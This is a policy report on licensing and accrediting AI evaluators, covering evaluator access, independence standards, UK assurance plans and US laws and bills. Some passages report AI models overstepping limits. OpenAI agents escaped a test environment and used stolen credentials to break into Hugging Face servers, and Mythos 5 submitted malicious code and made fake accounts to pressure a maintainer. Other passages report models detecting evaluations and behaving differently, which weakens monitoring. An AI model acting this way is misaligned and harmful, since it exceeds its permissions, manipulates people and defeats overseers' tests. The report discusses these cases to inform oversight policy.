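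Under a sunset law, a board or licence lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. Most licences survived. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons could find only eight cases in about forty years of an American state abolishing one. One would expect this from Friedman's argument about who lobbies legislators. In the Hoover Institution's *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026), the economist Steven Davis observed that licensing had expanded greatly over the past sixty years and that many requirements had become more onerous.

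States are trying again to control licensing boards, with newer sunset laws in Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio and a system for reviewing boards' rules in Mississippi. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre that favours looser licensing, recommends both approaches. Under Mississippi's system, set up in 2017 after the dental case, the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state must approve new rules from boards that practitioners control. These elected officials may have little time or expertise to use their veto well. There is still little good evidence on whether any of these newer laws improves prices or quality.

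Colorado's licence for funeral directors, one of the few to lapse, ended in 1983. The economists Brandon Pizzola and Alexander Tabarrok later used the change to show that the licence had raised wages in the trade. The reform looked successful until 2023, when investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the town of Penrose, whose owners had taken money for cremations and given some families fake ashes. The next year Colorado passed a law to bring the licence back. An embalming exam would probably not have stopped the owners, who were dishonest rather than unskilled. But Colorado had also not routinely inspected funeral homes, and an unannounced visit could have found the bodies much sooner.

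## How AI evaluators qualify today without a licence

AI evaluators need no licence, and no regulator routinely inspects their work, as was the case for Colorado's funeral directors after 1983. Anyone may test a model already on sale and publish the results. But many of the most useful tests take place before release, or on systems the developer uses only internally, and evaluators can run those only if the developer gives them access. Some American laws and bills now set requirements for outside assessors, but in late 2026 developers still decide who does most of this work.

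### Who evaluates frontier models

Governments run some of the best-equipped evaluation teams. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. It tested their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute belongs to a ten-member network that includes the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. The members compare methods and have run tests together.

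Outside government, METR, an American non-profit, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations, but these companies have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure use. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who run them. University researchers mostly test models that are already public.

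Commercial firms also evaluate AI systems. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute accepted Scale AI, which also supplies training data to developers, as its first independent evaluator. Four months later Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company. An evaluator's independence can therefore change soon after approval.

None of these evaluators had to pass an examination. They became known through published research and staff who had worked at AI companies, and then negotiated access case by case. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the contract terms and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which leaves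 the company to decide when that is.

### Access works as a credential

Past access to unreleased models works like a certificate. An evaluator that has tested one can tell the next developer, or a government, that a leading company trusted it, and it has gained experience that others can't get. Permission to test a model before its release works more like a licence, because nobody can do the work without it, but the developer being tested grants it.

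Developers have good reasons to be selective about evaluators. A careless one could leak a model's details or waste engineers' time just before a launch. But a developer also has a reason to avoid evaluators who might embarrass it, and outsiders can't easily tell why it turned one away.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single shared connection with a cap on use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these limits on companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

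Limited access can change the result of a test. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2 percent of attempts. An evaluator with time for 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one success, but an evaluator with time for only 10 has an 18 percent chance. Even a skilled evaluator may therefore miss the danger if given too little time.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is overstated, because companies don't choose which government institutes exist. But even those institutes mostly test unreleased models by invitation. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

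### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Evaluators need more than access to a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority over a test. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access that the test needs.

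Three researchers applied this distinction to twelve African projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. Each researcher classified every project separately, and the three then settled their disagreements.

| Who designed the tests | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two |
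| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |
| Africans | None needed, as no models were run | 2 | Limited to criticism and analysis |

Evaluators who design their own test but don't control the infrastructure it runs on have been at most partly independent. Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a test in African languages. It ran the test through OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI, so it could study only what was accessible through those services.

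The two most independent projects were fairly cheap. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, which a foundation paid for, and South Africa's SAfriSenti combined university hardware with rented computing. But these projects studied speech recognition and the sentiment of short texts. Testing whether a frontier model can carry out a long cyberattack costs far more and requires the developer's cooperation if the model is unreleased.

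Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, although the funder can refuse to renew it.

Governments divide the work in a similar way. The network's members held joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and each time the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya went from labelling answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain the division. The records also don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

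The division may have affected quality. In the third exercise, the AI systems that scored the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring system belonged to the institutes in charge.

By these criteria METR would probably count as partly independent. It designs its own tests and raises its own money, but it gets the models and some of the tokens from companies it assesses. Giving its staff a professional qualification wouldn't change its reliance on those companies.

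### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

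OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of the breach.

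The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three also wrote in the letter that they feared communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

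The two accounts may be partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can share information that company policy protects, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, and an evaluator can't easily find out what a cautious employee has left out.

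### Voluntary standards

Evaluators have begun to write minimum conditions for their own work. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded and chairs the forum (Transluce, *Governance*).

Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1 as requiring that evaluators can at least ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally examine its internal workings. Evaluators should have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their findings. They should also be open about their methods.

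Most of these conditions apply to the developer. They protect a good evaluator from interference, but an incompetent evaluator with generous access could also satisfy most of them. They are also demanding. None of the eight African projects that could be compared with AEF-1 documented all of its conditions, and Adan and colleagues suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, the AI Evaluator Forum set out terms for this in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Each company should also admit several evaluator organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. This would make it harder for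 a company to rely on one lenient evaluator, though it would still choose whom to admit.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent enough to set such rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the forum's twelve members share funders and that staff move between them and the industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's checks miss recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. They also allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop a developer from using the promise of future access to influence evaluators.

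The gaps involving jobs seem the easiest to fix. An evaluator could disclose past employment and job offers, and stay off assessments of a former employer for a year or two. A longer ban would exclude more qualified people, because many who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. Shared funding is harder to judge. Charities that worry about catastrophic AI risk might make evaluators too alarmist, but a donor with shares in a developer could make them too lenient.

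The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses more on the evaluator's competence. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a model could cause large-scale harm, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to their own testing. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and sound information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has been through the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable.

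The code requires no diploma or examination, so the developer is the first to judge who is qualified. A developer that reads the criteria strictly could conclude that nobody is. Officials have been trying to make the criteria more precise, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

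### A plan for accredited auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme. Individuals would first show a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability testing, information security or biosecurity. Firms could gain accreditation if they had enough qualified staff and sound quality controls.

People without accreditation could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. This would keep useful specialists involved and give newcomers a way to learn. But technical analysis may be most of the job when testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, so a narrow limit on these roles could exclude the people who know most about it. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics, including graduate students, because they doubt that the pool of disinterested auditors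 can otherwise grow fast enough.

The plan's "auditor of auditors" could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation, and governments would have final approval of its standards. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing. To check an auditor's work, the body could have a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access. It could also measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The plan would limit conflicts of interest with waiting periods between jobs in industry and auditing, and with standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

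Accreditation alone wouldn't bring auditors to the riskiest systems, because audit fees are small compared with the damages auditors might face in court. A sensible firm could therefore refuse the most important audits. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but not blanket immunity, which could leave nobody liable for a disaster.

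Some of the people who wrote the plan work for organisations that could seek accreditation under it, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Brundage works at AVERI, which former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. So few people have done this work that a plan written without any of them would probably be worse. But the people who know how to write the entry standard would also benefit if it kept competitors out.

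### Britain's three options

Britain is planning a credential for AI assurance, a much wider field. The government uses the term to mean checking whether any AI system is trustworthy, including systems that screen job applicants or help doctors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in this market, with about 12,500 employees, and found the quality of their services unclear. People could already obtain certificates in AI assurance, but UKAS, the national accreditation body, had not accredited any of the issuers. The government compared three ways to address these problems.

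| Option | What it would approve | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | Individual assessors | Needs training courses and an agreed boundary for the profession |
| Certify processes | A particular method, such as a bias audit | Slow and expensive, and could fix methods that are still changing |
| Accredit firms | Companies that assess AI systems | Too few technical standards to judge them against |

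The roadmap's "professional registration" would involve an assessment of skills, so it is closer to certification in Friedman's sense. The government preferred to start with individuals, but thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body immediately. It gave the UK Cyber Security Council as a model. Penetration testers now need the council's titles to do sensitive government work.

Research for the roadmap found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use. Auditors who examine a company's governance need leadership and strategy skills, while those who test its systems need deeper technical knowledge. A buyer might therefore learn little from a general certificate in AI assurance about whether its holder can test a frontier model.

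In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to start building the profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it, and Emma McGuigan is its chair. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and work out what information they require from clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

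Several of the consortium's members have an interest in the result. BCS offers professional memberships and certifications, and had called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared. Its chief executive, the consortium's vice-chair, said the group's duty was to create a profession whose members would ultimately hold "world-class registrations and certifications". McGuigan and both of the consortium's independent experts are BCS fellows. The founding members also include UKAS, which accredits certifiers, and the British Standards Institution, which sells standards and already offers algorithm audits.

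These bodies know how to run examinations and investigate complaints, so it makes sense to involve them. But a group with these members is unlikely to conclude that the field needs no credential. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that sells no certificates, is also a member and supports a profession, which suggests that self-interest isn't the only reason to support one. None of the founding members specialises in testing frontier models.

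Other organisations see a role for their existing standards and accredited services. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics as consistent with its own code, and said that existing assurance standards could apply to AI (*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, 2025). In the United States, the head of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, called for more attention to who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). That is a fair question, but a strict accreditation rule would also help firms that are already accredited. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

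### How long an evaluator's knowledge lasts

An examination needs questions whose answers stay correct for some time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, which gives some idea of what experts can already agree on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, check whether the model may have seen the questions in training, try hard to bring out its full ability, and record every change they make to the test. An examiner could reasonably test all of this, and most of it should still be correct in five years.

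The guidance covers only automatically scored tests that somebody else has built. It leaves out tests of agents on long tasks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to design a new test or interpret the results. This omitted work is much of a frontier evaluator's job, and the methods for it are changing quickly.

One reason is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An evaluator who sees such a model behave well can't be sure it would do the same in ordinary use. The technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes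 that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. If suspicion makes a model more cautious, it will look safer in tests than it is. Evaluators now have to estimate this effect, and there is no settled method for doing so that an examiner could test them on.

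Even experienced evaluators have had to change their methods quickly. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No harm resulted, but AISI (2026) has since worked extensively on the security and monitoring of its tests. An exam written that spring on how to contain a model during a test might have needed revision by the autumn.

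Tests also need replacing as models improve, because a test no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all score about 95 percent. Replacements can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. An examining body that wanted candidates to practise on realistic tasks would face similar costs.

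Methods for auditing whole systems are even less settled. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model itself. Nearly two thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and the proposals took more than 28 forms. The main search was in late 2024, so practice may have become more uniform since.

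AI systems also do a growing part of the evaluation. In Anthropic's audits, an AI investigator examines each transcript and another model scores it. According to the government institutes' guidance, AI often grades the answers in automated tests, and AISI describes it as typical for one frontier model to monitor another. These examples don't show what share of the work AI does, but using AI this way changes what a human evaluator needs to know. Someone who used to read and grade answers now has to judge whether an AI grader is reliable.

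The guidance recommends comparing the AI's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. That sample may need to be large to reveal rare mistakes. If a grader is wrong once in every 100 answers, a person who checks 50 at random has about a 61 percent chance of finding no mistakes. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the person would have to check about 300.

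## US laws and bills on who may assess frontier developers

In December 2026, no American law required a licence to evaluate a frontier model. Illinois had passed the first law that will require large developers to hire an outside auditor, and Connecticut had created a pilot scheme to officially approve a few verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license some assessors, while a draft bill by Anthropic would only require evaluators to register. The FRONTIER Act has two rows in the table because it contains two separate checks.

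| Measure | Who may do the assessment | Which developers need one | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Any competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved organisations | None, as developers volunteer | Law; starts in October 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | As in Illinois | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Bill |
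| FRONTIER Act: risk assessment | Licensed organisations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Frontier developers | Draft under revision |

### Illinois requires competence but no licence

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out. California and New York already had similar laws, but those only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. It had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG.

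Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. From 1 January 2028, the developer must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law and its own framework.

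The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A firm can therefore qualify through its staff and contractors, and no individual has to pass an examination. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

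The law doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. It is less clear whether the rule covers a non-profit such as METR, which accepts free use of developers' models, or one whose donors hold shares in AI companies.

No official approves the auditor beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to have the required audit, and could presumably argue that an audit by an incompetent firm doesn't count. But the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or about 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer covered. The law sets no penalty for the auditor.

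Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for frontier AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. It suggests that developers consider cybersecurity auditors who could learn about frontier models by 2028.

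Such firms might do this job reasonably well, because an auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised without being able to design better ones. But a developer can make such an audit easier to pass by promising less.

### Connecticut's voluntary pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot scheme running from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI models against standards for preventing harm. An earlier version, described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), would have required the department to sign an agreement with each IVO on which harms the IVO would cover. The final law dropped this requirement and relies on what the IVO proposes in its application.

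Each applicant must describe its staff's qualifications and its policies on conflicts of interest. It also chooses the harms it will check for, defines an acceptable level of risk for each and explains how it will measure that risk. Five IVOs could therefore apply five different standards, which is useful in an experiment but will make the state's approval harder for the public to interpret. The IVOs needn't deal with catastrophic risks at all, because the scheme also covers harms such as breaches of privacy.

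State approval here is a form of certification, since other evaluators can work without it. Developers don't have to take part either. The main benefit of doing so is that a developer sued over an injury or property damage can show that an approved IVO had verified its model against that kind of harm. The developer can't use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency, or if it misled the IVO or ignored a required correction. This may not attract many developers, since they could often offer evidence of outside testing in such a lawsuit anyway.

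The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes a harm that the IVO's programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the whole pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Because there will be at most five IVOs and developers join voluntarily, the evaluation will probably show more about whether developers wanted to join than about whether their models became safer.

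### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among five co-sponsors. The bill followed a discussion draft from June, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

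The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit of "large frontier developers". Its audit rules closely follow those in Illinois, including the phrase "demonstrated competence", and don't require the auditor to have a licence. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

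Both checks apply only to developers with substantial revenue as well as high spending. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI in three years but earned only $40 million would need neither check, however dangerous its models were. The revenue requirement is odd in a bill that covers risks from models a developer uses only internally, because a company with nothing on sale may have little revenue. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

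The IVO's task is also much harder than the auditor's. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO would have to estimate both. A team that is good at testing whether a model can help build a weapon has no special ability to predict how much the model will contribute to medicine. Two honest IVOs could agree about a model's risk but disagree about whether it was acceptable, because they estimated the benefits differently.

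### Getting an IVO licence

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, to license IVOs. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Each applicant would then submit a plan describing its tests, how it would get developers to correct weaknesses and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

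The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models assessed reach an acceptable level of safety. Perhaps nobody could meet this standard if it were read literally. Brundage and colleagues think the two highest levels of audit assurance are not yet feasible, and even the best evaluator can't ensure that a developer follows its advice. An official could read the phrase more generously, so the difficulty of getting a licence would depend heavily on who held the post.

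An applicant would also have to show independence from the whole AI industry, not only from the developer it assesses. The rules would require IVOs to report their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill doesn't say how much independence is enough. Many experienced evaluators recently worked for developers, so a strict rule could exclude organisations that employ them.

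The bill itself forbids developers to make the fees of compliance auditors, who are unlicensed, depend on the result, but it leaves conflicts of interest at licensed IVOs to the rules. Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, and the bill does not limit how often they could switch.

The Under Secretary would also have to set up procedures for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons could judge whether an applicant's tests were realistic, which most officials couldn't do alone. But the bill doesn't say who may sit on the panels, so members could come from existing IVOs and advise on their own competitors, or from developers and advise on their future assessors.

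The organisation holds the licence, and its staff need none. An IVO could therefore hire a self-taught hacker without a degree, provided the Under Secretary accepted its plan. Britain's consortium on AI assurance, by contrast, plans to certify people. The disadvantage of the American design is that someone who signed a misleading report would have no licence to lose and could move to another IVO.

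Subcontracting would make it easier for small specialists to enter the system. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to another organisation, apparently even an unlicensed one. The subcontractor would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the result. A small group of biologists could then test for biological risks without building an organisation able to assess a whole company, though they would still need a licence-holder willing to hire them.

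### Losing the licence, and immunity from lawsuits

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan was misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan, or that it had lost its independence. Obsolete methods would also be a ground for revocation, which is unusual for a licence but sensible in a field that changes so quickly. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

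This defence gives an IVO a reason to report weaknesses even when its client would rather it didn't. The strength of that reason depends on how likely officials are to discover a lenient report. Suppose a client is worth $20 million a year to an IVO, and a tough report makes losing that client 20 percentage points more likely, for an expected cost of $4 million. If the licence is worth $60 million in future income, a lenient report is more profitable unless it raises the chance of revocation by more than about 7 percentage points.

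Officials would have one good way to find lenient reports. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which amounts to a back-check. But the bill sets no minimum number of these, so a busy or unsympathetic official might never order one.

Detection matters more because revocation is almost the only penalty an IVO would face. The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, and it protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could not sue an IVO for carelessness or for property losses alone. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw that led to a $2 billion cyberattack in which nobody was hurt, the owners of the damaged systems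 would have no claim against it.

This immunity goes much further than the good-faith protection Brundage and colleagues proposed. But the bill doesn't clearly protect subcontractors, who might do some of the riskiest testing.

### When the duty to hire an IVO would begin

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids penalising developers for failing to hire an IVO when none exists. But the bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an Under Secretary who thought no applicant good enough, or who disliked the scheme, could postpone the duty indefinitely.

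The process would be slow even without obstruction. If a version of the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due in late December, and the first licence might follow in mid-2028. Developers would then have until mid-2029 to hire an IVO, whose first report might not arrive until the end of 2029.

The opposite problem could arise once the first IVO is licensed. Every very large developer's time to hire an IVO would start running, even if that IVO had room for only one client. If four developers needed an IVO, the only one available could charge almost anything, and the three developers left without one might face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't specify what those three should do.

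Congress would at least get early warning of a shortage. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry. It could recommend changes but not make them. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when there might not yet be a market to study.

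### What follows a bad report

An IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another week to comment on the response. The developer would also publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to send a further report within a week.

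A bad report would not in itself stop a developer from releasing a model. The developer could face fines if it didn't respond, but the bill doesn't directly require it to make the changes the IVO recommends. The Under Secretary's rules could add that requirement.

The government could use its strongest power only in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and during that time courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After that, the Secretary could issue renewable 90-day orders, which the developer could challenge in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison.

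A bad audit has milder consequences in Illinois, where the law gives nobody the power to suspend a model. An audit can show the attorney general that a developer has violated the law by breaking its own framework, but officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report. In Connecticut, the main consequence is that the IVO suspends or revokes its verification, which the law doesn't require developers to have.

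*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft also has a 72-hour rule. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would have to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's, and that the court would defer to neither. A skilled evaluator's warning would therefore count for less than under the FRONTIER Act, but a false alarm or an official with a grudge would also be less likely to stop a safe model.

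### Licence or registration

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the requirements later.

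Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reported. This seems likely if nobody checks the work. But licensed IVOs could compete the same way while staying just strict enough to keep their licences. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit doesn't require a licensed auditor either, but both it and the Illinois audit set a standard of competence that an official can enforce against the developer.

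The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend it partly because it would limit regulation to the companies that matter most. Obernolte said it would give developers clear rules, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that it would cover only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois AI safety law, argued for putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

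Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes the IVO model, wants governments to decide which outcomes matter and approved private bodies to develop the tests. It argues that these bodies can hire experts and update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. This argument is persuasive for the tests but less so for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a political judgement as well as a technical one. Connecticut lets each IVO propose its own definition of acceptable risk, while the FRONTIER Act supplies a general definition and leaves IVOs to apply it.

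Registration has advantages too. New evaluators could start work quickly, the government would not have to choose a standard before anyone knew which methods worked, and officials would have less power to exclude evaluators they disliked. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself after being targeted by a capricious executive branch. That may explain the draft, and the worry about officials' power has some basis, because the FRONTIER Act would give one appointed official great influence over who becomes an IVO. But Congress could address that worry and still keep standards for evaluators by letting rejected applicants appeal quickly to an independent panel.

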